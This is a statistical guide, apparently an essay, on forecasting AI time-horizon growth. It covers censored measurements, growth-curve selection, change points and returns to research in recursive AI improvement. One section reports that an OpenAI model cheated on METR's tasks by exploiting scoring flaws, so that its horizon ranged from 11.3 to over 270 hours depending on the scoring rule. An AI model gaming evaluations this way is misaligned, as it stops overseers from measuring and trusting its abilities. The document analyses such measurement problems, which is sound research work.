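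In an invented example, one system has a horizon of exactly 4 hours, and a system released a year later has a horizon of at least 16 hours. The forecaster again starts from 1.8 ± 0.6 doublings a year, or 203 days per doubling. Treating 16 hours as a measurement raises the estimated growth rate to 1.87 doublings a year, or 195 days per doubling. Treating it as a lower bound raises the estimate to 2.13, or 171 days. The posterior standard deviation is also larger with the lower bound, 0.52 instead of 0.48, because a lower bound contains less information than a measurement.

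The limit depends on the recorded task lengths. If correcting for noise lowers horizons of this size by 30%, "at least 16 hours" becomes at least 11.2 hours, and the estimate in the example becomes 181 days.

Leaving the system out would be worse than either, because the omitted systems would be the most capable ones. METR also skips some releases because its staff have limited time. Those gaps do little harm as long as the reason for skipping a system is unrelated to how well it would have scored.

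A test near its ceiling can still provide a range. *Think Fast* is a test suite that measures what AI systems can do without writing out their reasoning first, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed nearly all of it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. The likelihood term for such a range is the area under the bell curve between its two ends. Entering the midpoint as a measurement would ignore that the ends are almost three doublings apart.

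### A scoring rule that matters more than sampling error

The censoring formula assumes that everyone agrees on which attempts succeeded. Deciding this was the main difficulty when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and scored those attempts.

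METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A third treatment gave 71 hours. Tabbit (2026) gives 95% intervals of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate.

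The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, that is about 20 months of progress. The sampling interval around 11.3 hours covers only 3 doublings, and running Sol more times would not settle which scoring rule to use. The interval around 71 hours is wider than the gap between the rules, but its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. No task in the suite is nearly that long, so the upper end depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

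How to score a run in which the system cheated depends on the question. Someone who wants finished work gets nothing useful from a run in which the system exploited a flaw in the scoring, so counting it as a failure makes sense. A forecaster estimating Sol's latent capability has a harder problem, because a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Scoring the run as either a success or a failure assumes we know whether it could have.

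A forecaster can treat the right rule for scoring cheating as unknown, give each rule a probability, and average the likelihoods using those probabilities as weights. Averaging the horizons would be a mistake. The geometric mean of 11.3 and 270 hours is 55 hours, which none of the three rules gives. The forecaster should also apply the same rule to every system in the trend. If only recent systems cheat often, counting cheating as failure makes growth look slower than the other rules would.

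### The latest readings and longer tasks

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart for the 228-task suite ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presents results for abilities that matter to AI research. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while AI systems remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

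The much longer tasks in this update make it possible to measure more capable models, but METR can rarely afford to have several professionals spend weeks on one task, so the lengths of these tasks depend more on estimates. If the noise stays the same on the log scale, an estimate of 160 hours for a task from a group centred on 40 hours shrinks to 77 hours. Experts may well be less accurate about month-long projects than about day-long ones, in which case the estimate should shrink further.

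Measurements from a new suite also have to be comparable with those from the old one. In January 2026, METR combined new measurements with old ones for three early models that it had not retested, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. The two Anthropic models in the worked example had horizons 7% and 11% longer on the new suite than on the old, a negligible difference over a trend of many doublings. A change to much longer and more open-ended tasks could produce a larger shift. A forecaster should estimate that shift from systems tested on both suites and include its uncertainty in the trend.

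*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's coding agents completed real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two rates, with each range placed at its midpoint on a log scale, crosses 50% at a task length of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Even the October figure is far below the 16 hours for Mythos Preview, although the systems and tasks are different.

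The implied doubling time is about five months, fairly close to METR's 131 days. Each curve is based on only two points, and both crossings lie at or below the short end of the measured tasks. Success also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the horizon as much as several months of progress would. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human hours, so these figures are vulnerable to the same errors as METR's untimed tasks.

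## Choosing the shape of the growth curve

A single doubling time fully describes growth only if growth is exponential. If the doubling time is getting shorter or longer, a forecaster also has to estimate how quickly it is changing. The measurements so far contain much less information about that change than about the doubling time itself.

### Four shapes and their doubling times

Let $H$ be the time horizon and $L = \log_2 H$, so that $L$ rises by 1 with every doubling. All four curves in the table start at one hour with a doubling time of four months. The other constants are invented. On the quadratic curve, the number of doublings per year rises by one each year. The singular curve becomes infinite after four years, and the saturating curve has a ceiling of 32 hours.

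| Shape | Formula | Doubling time | Horizon after 1 year | Horizon after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $L = a + bt$ | Constant | 8 hours | 512 hours |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | $L = a + bt + ct^2$ | Shrinks but never reaches zero | 11 hours | 11,600 hours |
| Finite-time singular | $L = a - k\log_2(T - t)$ | Shrinks to zero at date $T$ | 11 hours | 102,000 hours |
| Saturating | $H = K/(1 + e^{-s(t-m)})$ | Lengthens until no doubling is left | 7 hours | 30 hours |

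On this singular curve, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. The first takes 3.84 months, the next 3.53 and the next 3.25. Infinitely many doublings take 48 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. An infinite horizon makes sense as a measurement. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out, an AI system that succeeds at half or more of all tasks, however long they are, has an infinite 50% horizon by definition. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must have been faster than exponential.

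A saturating curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint $m$, so it never doubles again after that date. The horizon can rise much further after the midpoint if the ceiling is on ability, which corresponds to $L$, than if it is on the horizon itself.

After one year, the four horizons differ by at most a factor of 1.6. METR's standard errors for single systems in the worked example were about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, so a year of data could hardly distinguish the curves. After three years, the horizons range from 30 hours to about 51 years of full-time work.

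### Why several shapes fit the same data

Jonas Moss ran into this problem with real data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He combined his statistical model of abilities and task difficulties with four growth curves: an exponential, a quadratic, a saturating curve with a ceiling on ability, and a power law in time with an estimated exponent, which allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential. All four fitted the results from METR's enlarged suite about equally well. The table gives the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. Moss associates the 125-year threshold with the automated coder in forecasts by the group AI Futures.

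| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

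To compare the fits, Moss used the expected log predictive density, or ELPD. It measures how much probability a model gives to results it has not seen:

$$\text{ELPD} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

Here $y_i$ is one result and $y_{-i}$ is all the others. The forecaster withholds each result in turn, predicts it from the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The score is the sum of these logarithms. Extra parameters don't automatically raise the score, because a curve that follows the noise in the other results predicts the withheld one badly.

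The scores of the four curves differed by at most about 6 points, which means that the best curve gave the withheld results about 400 times as much probability as the worst. But this difference is a sum of many small gains and losses, and a few unusual results can change it. In an invented example, one curve beats another by an average of 0.003 points on each of 2,000 independent results, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The total difference is 6 points, with a standard error of $0.15 \times \sqrt{2000} = 6.7$, so the curve with the higher score could easily have the lower one on a new set of tasks.

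To judge whether a 6-point difference between two curves' scores is large, a forecaster needs the standard error of that difference. Moss gives a standard error for each curve's score, but the separate errors are not enough, because much of the uncertainty comes from tasks that are hard to predict under any curve, and it cancels when the forecaster subtracts one score from the other.

Leaving out single results is also a weak test of a growth curve, because an AI system's other results show roughly how capable it is, whatever the trend looks like. A harder test is to withhold all results from later systems and predict them from the results of earlier ones.

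Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, scored its predictions for the following six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line did best.

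Epoch AI then dropped observations to see whether the ranking changed. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. It cautions that the three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training.

Past growth data constrain the date of a singularity even less. The growth rate of the singular curve in the first table is proportional to $1/(T-t)$, so the rate rises by 21% between 2023 and 2026 if the singularity is in 2040, and by 9% if it is in 2060. METR's 95% interval for the average rate since 2023 already extends about 20% in each direction, so horizons measured over those three years are about equally probable under both dates. When the likelihood is nearly the same for all dates, the posterior stays close to the prior,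 as Moss's posterior for the date did. Only a very near singularity would be clearly detectable, such as one in 2028, for which the rate would have risen by 150%.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so by this estimate growth had already begun to slow.

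A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. The models released just before and after this curve's midpoint in June 2025, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's older suite. The curve's typical error in fitting a model's horizon is only about 5 minutes, so it must have passed near 100 minutes at the midpoint. This gives a testable prediction that horizons will level off at roughly 200 minutes.

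The simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast, because later models went far past its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the older suite, although its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes still included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. Applying both of the largest reductions METR found, 35% for the choice of success curve and 40% for leaving out the public tasks, would still leave 4.7 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or about 11 after a 30% correction for noisy task lengths.

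The sigmoid's close fit to past data was partly due to the scoring. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they measure horizons in minutes, so the longest horizons dominate. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two seconds adds less than 0.1. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, where a tenfold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they scored the curves on the same data used to fit them.

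Ge and colleagues also propose a version in which a model's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. A new technology often improves quickly at first and then levels off. If the contributions multiply, a second technology can keep the total growing after the first has slowed. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate, and levels off after the last midpoint. In their fit, the midpoint is November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

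The forecasts from this version and from METR's exponential diverge only after about July 2026. METR's chart for the 228-task suite ends before then, so we can't tell from it whether the plateau came when forecast. But both forecasts were already too low. An exponential with a seven-month doubling time that passed through 173 minutes in November 2025 would have reached about 4 hours by February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month.

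The two-part version assumes a long-run plateau, because growth modeled with a fixed number of sigmoids must eventually stop. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would prevent that plateau. A forecaster could instead put a prior on the arrival of the next such breakthrough, but the historical data provide very few cases to base it on.

METR considered more complicated curves in its original paper but kept the exponential. A straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for at least 96% of the variation with only two parameters, while linear and hyperbolic curves in ordinary units fitted poorly. With only 12 frontier models, curves with more parameters would probably have fit the noise. The early part of a saturating curve also looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR argued that without signs of levelling off, the data can't show whether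 or when a plateau will come.

This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it is not evidence against one. METR's original forecast for a one-month horizon had an 80% interval about two years wide. METR said that this interval left out possible future changes in the trend, and that most of its uncertainty came from those changes and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

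Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but argues against assuming that the slowdown starts at the time of the analysis. Its example is official forecasts for solar power, which repeatedly predicted that growth was about to flatten. A forecaster who expects a plateau because of a known limit, such as the supply of chips or electricity, can put that limit into the prior, but the shape of the curve so far does not reveal such a limit.

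### A growth rate that changes

A constant rate and a smoothly accelerating one are not the only possibilities, because growth could also have switched from one steady rate to another. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times for three periods, each on the older and the enlarged suite:

| Models included | Older suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
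| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The periods overlap, so these are not three independent estimates. Every model in the bottom row also belongs to the two rows above it.

Part of the acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also have exaggerated the acceleration, since leading models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024.

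The ECI does not use task lengths, so the change in its growth rate supports the idea of a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to 17 record-setting scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit puts the break on 8 April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. But benchmark designers respond to what current models can do, so the same distortion could affect both measures.

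Epoch AI checked whether the two-line fit was enough of an improvement to justify its extra parameters. It used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter and can be converted into a rough Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability under one model to its probability under the other. The Bayes factor was 5.7 in favour of a break, so a forecaster who began with even odds would then give the break a probability of 85%. This may be too high, because Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break but counted the date as only one extra parameter.

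The date and size of the break are also uncertain. In resampled data, the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. The interval ends just before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* similarly dates the faster trend in METR's horizons to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on it. This is in some tension with Epoch AI's later analysis, in which separate lines for reasoning models predicted best.

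Korenblit, a data science student, replied to Moss's analysis and extended it to allow for errors in the human timings. Korenblit also added a curve with one break, and its fitted slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 at the break in early 2024. Korenblit then used stacking, which finds the mixture of models that best predicts withheld results. The curve with a break got 64% of the weight against a plain exponential, a result Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

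Change-point models assume that the growth rate is constant except for a jump on an unknown date. A Bayesian version gives a prior probability to each possible date and to no jump, and the forecast averages over all of these possibilities. This is safer than choosing by eye where the data should start, because a forecaster who tries several starting dates will often find one that makes recent growth look unusually fast.

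Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be gradual rather than a single break. A state-space model allows for this by letting the rate drift a little in every period:

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad L_t = L_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad y_t = L_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the number of doublings in period $t$, $L_t$ is the logarithm of the true horizon, and $y_t$ is its measured value, with error $\varepsilon_t$. The drift $\eta_t$ has standard deviation $q$, which determines how quickly old data lose relevance.

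One step of such a model takes only the precision formula. Suppose that older models gave an estimate of 1.8 doublings a year with an error of 0.3, and that newer models alone give 4.1 with an error of 0.8. The two rates are close to METR's long-run and post-2024 trends, but the errors are stipulated. Since the rate may have drifted between the two periods, the old estimate's variance as a guide to the current rate is $0.3^2 + q^2$. With $q = 1.0$ this is 1.09, and the combined estimate is

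$$\frac{1.8/1.09 + 4.1/0.64}{1/1.09 + 1/0.64} = 3.25$$

doublings a year, or about 112 days per doubling. With $q = 0.2$ the variance is only 0.13, and the result is 2.19, or about 167 days.

| Possible drift, $q$ | Weight of the new estimate | Doubling time now (95% interval) | Doubling time one period later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 175 days (139–238) | 175 days (139–238) |
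| 0.2 | 17% | 167 days (129–236) | 167 days (124–255) |
| 1.0 | 63% | 112 days (81–182) | 112 days (66–394) |

The last column adds another period of drift to the forecast. A forecaster who allows a large drift can accept that growth recently became much faster, but must also accept that it could change just as much again. It would be inconsistent to use the large drift to reach 112 days and then extrapolate that rate for years with a narrow interval.

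The data provide some evidence about the drift. The two estimates differ by 2.3 doublings a year, and a gap of that size is about 4.5 times as probable with a drift of 1.0 as with 0.2. A forecaster who started from even odds would give the larger drift a probability of 82%, and the averaged rate would imply about 119 days per doubling. But this inference comes from a single change, and the forecaster would need several more periods to learn how often the rate changes and by how much.

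More recent data have not settled whether the fast pace will last. Poleg gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, from a METR results file that runs to April 2026, almost the same as in January. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies would no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning so quickly. A change-point model with only one jump rules out such a return in advance.

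Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't understand the causes of a trend should, by default, set the median time until its next change equal to the time since its last one. In the simplest form of this rule, a trend that has lasted $t$ years continues for at least $x$ more with probability $t/(t+x)$. Counting from 2019, the chance that AI's rapid progress ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But a forecaster interested in the current growth rate should count from the acceleration in 2024, which gives a 50% chance that growth will speed up or slow down within two years.

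### Averaging over shapes

When the data don't show which growth curve is right, a forecaster can give each curve a probability and combine the forecasts. For example, Moss's exponential curve gives a mean date of July 2032 for the 125-year horizon, and his quadratic curve gives December 2029. With equal weights, the average date is around the end of March 2031, which is before the exponential curve's 95% interval begins and more than a year after the quadratic curve's mean date.

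The forecaster should therefore average the probabilities instead of only the dates. If we approximate each interval by a bell curve whose two sides have different widths, the combined 95% interval runs from about autumn 2028 to summer 2033. That is nearly five years, compared with 28 months for the exponential curve alone.

The chance of reaching a 125-year horizon before 2031 is roughly 80% with the quadratic curve and under 1% with the exponential. Weighting the two curves equally gives about 40%, and putting 20% of the weight on the quadratic gives about 16%. Since both curves fit the past about equally well, the averaged forecast depends almost entirely on how plausible the forecaster found each curve before seeing the data. The forecaster should report the weights and the separate forecasts along with the average.

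Giving each curve equal weight favors whichever type of growth has the most curves on the forecaster's list. If the list consists of Moss's exponential, quadratic and power-law curves, faster-than-exponential growth gets two thirds of the weight because two of the three curves describe it. It is better to divide the probability first among broad possibilities, such as steady growth, acceleration and saturation, and then among the curves within each.

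A saturating curve may level off before the horizon reaches 125 years. With a third of the weight each on the exponential, quadratic and saturating curves, there is almost a one-third chance that the horizon never reaches that threshold. The forecast date then has no mean, and its median moves to about July 2032. The forecaster should report the probability of never reaching the threshold separately.

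Averaging the curves can't add a possibility that none of them contains. All four of Moss's curves are smooth, so no weighted average of them can represent a sudden change of pace in 2027. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the curves share, such as errors in the recorded task lengths. If the longest tasks are shorter than recorded, all of Moss's forecast dates are probably too early, and the spread between the curves doesn't reflect this error.

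## Estimating whether progress speeds itself up when research inputs are uncertain

Past data barely distinguish steady growth from acceleration, so a forecaster needs other grounds for weighting the two. One is the mechanism that could cause acceleration, in which AI systems help develop their successors. Whether this loop speeds up depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. Estimating r requires measuring both research inputs and the resulting progress, and the inputs are often harder to measure.

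### The Jones law of motion

Erdil and colleagues estimate r from the growth equation given earlier, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

As before, $A$ is research output, such as software efficiency, and $I$ is research input. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves its growth rate unless research input rises, because new ideas get harder to find.

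In steady growth the left side is constant, so the right side must be too. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\lambda g_I - \beta g_A = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_I$ are the growth rates of output and input.

With a fixed number of researchers and a positive $\beta$, this law never produces runaway growth, because every advance slows the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what changes when AI systems do all the research. Research labour is then the available computing power $C$ times the efficiency $A$ with which AI systems use it. Putting $I = CA$ into the law gives

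$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Even with $C$ fixed, the growth rate now rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which means r above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different number, the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$.)

Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, each doubling takes 87% as long, and the whole infinite series takes 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long and the whole series takes 15 times as long as the first. So r determines whether successive doublings get shorter, but how quickly they shorten depends on $\lambda-\beta$.

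The threshold of 1 assumes that AI labour can replace every research input. If research also needs experiments, and the computing power for them doesn't grow, then doubling efficiency less than doubles the total input. If the input grows as $A^s$, with $s$ below 1, runaway growth requires $s \times r$ to exceed 1. With $s = 0.5$, for example, $r$ must be above 2.

The threshold for r can also be lower than 1. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, the research input is capital, and better technology raises economic output, which funds more capital. If a 1% increase in capital raises output by $\alpha$%, growth keeps accelerating as long as $r + \alpha$ exceeds 1. When $\alpha$ is one third, the threshold for r is two thirds.

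### Inputs and outputs that rise together

If input and output both grow exponentially, the data determine r but not the two exponents. A field with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce the same data as one with 0.3 and 0.2, but progress in the first would accelerate about twice as fast once AI systems took over the research.

Real series are never perfectly smooth, so they contain some information about the separate exponents. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much. If the logarithms of input and output have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ observations are worth only

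$$n(1 - \rho^2)$$

for estimating either exponent. They apply it to data on US productivity and the number of US researchers from 1948 to 2014, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had assembled. Productivity here means how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The correlation is 0.974, so 67 yearly points are worth $67 \times (1 - 0.949)$, or about 3.

As one would expect from this, their fit has wide errors for $\lambda$, estimated at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and $\beta$, estimated at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. The estimate of r is about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.056 as long as $\lambda$ is positive. Dividing the growth rates, 1.41% a year by 5.15%, gives a similar 0.27.

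But the data do not firmly establish that $\lambda$ is positive. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the law to 100 resampled datasets, the estimate of $\lambda$ was negative in 6 of them, and a standard test could not reject zero (p = 0.13). If $\lambda$ were zero, the number of researchers would have no effect on productivity. Any two rising series have a ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other, so a precise estimate of r is useful only if there is separate evidence that the chosen input matters.

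### Chess, and four fields with one observation each

The Jones law describes smooth progress, so it needs a random element before it can provide a likelihood. Solving the equation shows that $A^{\beta}$ rises in proportion to the accumulated total of $I^{\lambda}$. Research input therefore works like a clock that runs faster when more people are working. Erdil and colleagues put the noise on the same clock:

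$$dA = \theta A^{1-\beta}\,dz + \sigma A^{1-\beta/2}\,dW, \qquad dz = I^{\lambda}\,dt$$

Here $z$ is the time on that clock, $dW$ is a small normal shock, independent from one moment to the next, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Over four units of clock time, expected progress is four times as large as over one unit, but the typical error only doubles, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Erdil and colleagues found that the estimates of $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $r$ also depended substantially on whether researchers working at the same time share the same luck.

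They applied a version of this law that allowed for sudden jumps to Stockfish, an open-source chess program. One such jump occurred in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The output was the program's efficiency, calculated from 255 measurements of playing strength. The input was the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes.

Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio puts r at 2.4. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the data most probable, gives $\lambda = 0.39$, $\beta = 0.48$ and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. The ratio assumes steady growth, but with the fitted exponents and average growth rates, efficiency growth would have been slowing by roughly 15% a year. A forecaster who relied on the ratio would have been confident that r exceeds 1, but the fit suggests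 the chance is only about one in eight.

Testing activity varied more than the number of US researchers did, so the chess data determine both exponents reasonably well. They also provide evidence that testing affects progress. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, it assigned the later results about 16 times as much probability as a version in which testing had no effect. Part of this relationship could be reverse causation, because developers may test more when improvements seem within reach.

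Erdil and colleagues had only one overall growth figure each for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) and linear programming. They measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers in each field. They started from the very wide half-Cauchy priors described earlier.

| Field | Yearly input growth implied by the ratio | Simple ratio | Posterior median of r | 90% range |
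|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that field's output figure has the weakest support. Its two-year doubling time was derived from the usual doubling time for hardware and a claim that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues call these results tentative because a single observation can't show whether the law fits a field.

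The results also depend on the time scale behind the prior, which determines how fast a field probably moved at the start. A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. It sets $\lambda$ to 1, ignores noise, and assumes the field's initial pace is known. For linear programming, r is 1.5 if the initial pace equalled the later average. If the field started twice as fast as that average, progress must have slowed while inputs grew, which suggests steeply diminishing returns, and r falls to 0.87. If it started half as fast, r rises to about 9.

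For computer vision, the same two changes give 1.3 and 1.7. Efficiency in that field doubled about 13 times in the period, so the starting pace has little influence on the total. Efficiency in linear programming doubled only about three times in twenty years, so the starting pace matters more. An estimate of r from a slow-moving field therefore needs to be checked with other time scales before anyone relies on it.

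### When the research input is itself an estimate

The ranges in the table are calculated as if author counts measured research input exactly, but the counts depend on how broadly a field is defined. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of a young field usually gives much faster input growth than a broad one, because the count starts from fewer people.

For computer vision, suppose that the error in each growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural-log scale, so that the measured rate is typically off by a factor of 1.35. This figure is stipulated. Since $\log r = \log g_A - \log g_I$, independent errors combine to

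$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.424$$

With a flat prior on $\log r$, the posterior is a bell curve centred on $\ln 1.45 = 0.372$ with this standard deviation. Its 90% interval runs from $e^{0.372 - 1.645 \times 0.424}$ to $e^{0.372 + 1.645 \times 0.424}$, or about 0.7 to 2.9. The probability that r exceeds 1 is the area above zero on the log scale:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.372}{0.424}\right) = 0.81$$

The published range of 0.82 to 2.42 is narrower than the one calculated above, even though it accounts for random progress and unknown exponents, which that calculation leaves out. We can roughly combine the two by treating the published posterior as a bell curve on the log scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.33, and adding an error of 0.3 for the inputs. The range becomes 0.7 to 3.0, and the chance that r exceeds 1 is 79%.

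These calculations assume that the input estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the author count leaves out an input that grew faster than the number of authors, as computing power for experiments may well have, r is too high. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by how much an organisation spends on each. In computer vision, the number of authors grew by about 0.64 a year on the log scale. If half the spending had gone on computing power that quadrupled every year, input growth would have been 1.01 and r would be $0.924/1.01 = 0.91$ instead of 1.45. The spending share and the growth of computing power are invented, but the example shows that one missing input can move r across the threshold.

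### Uplift as an auxiliary quantity

A count of researchers also leaves out the help they get from AI. If AI tools make each researcher 40% more productive, research input rises even when nobody is hired. Any recent estimate of r therefore depends on the size of this productivity gain, called uplift.

The best-known measurement is METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, published in July 2025. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task in the developers' own projects and compared completion times. The developers took 19% longer with AI, which surprised both them and the experts who had made forecasts. Given the trial's sampling error, the 95% range is roughly 2% to 39% longer.

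That range describes one trial, with its particular developers, projects and tools. A later reanalysis asked what the average effect would be over many such trials. It splits the measured effect $y$, the logarithm of the ratio of completion times, into three parts:

$$y = \mu + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect across possible studies, $\delta$ is this study's deviation from that average, with standard deviation $\tau$, and $\varepsilon$ is sampling error. A single study provides almost no information about $\tau$, so the reanalysis took priors for it from collections of randomised trials in medicine and economics, where typical values were 0.22 and 0.31.

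A simplified version of the model sets $\tau$ to 0.25 and uses a flat prior on $\mu$. The trial's effect is 0.174 with a sampling error of 0.08, so the error of $\mu$ is $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.26$. Including $\tau$ lowers the probability that AI tools slowed developers down on average from 98.5% to 75%.

The full reanalysis gives 66% to 79%, depending on the prior. Most versions also shrink the estimated average slowdown, to as little as 12%. Even with the narrowest prior, another trial could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from half as long to 2.4 times as long with AI tools. So the trial is compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns elsewhere. Medicine and economics are only rough guides to how much the effects of AI tools vary between studies, and the variation could well be larger. The tools have also improved since the trial.

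The follow-up evidence is more favourable to AI but less rigorous. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but the developers in the trial had misjudged how AI affected their own work.

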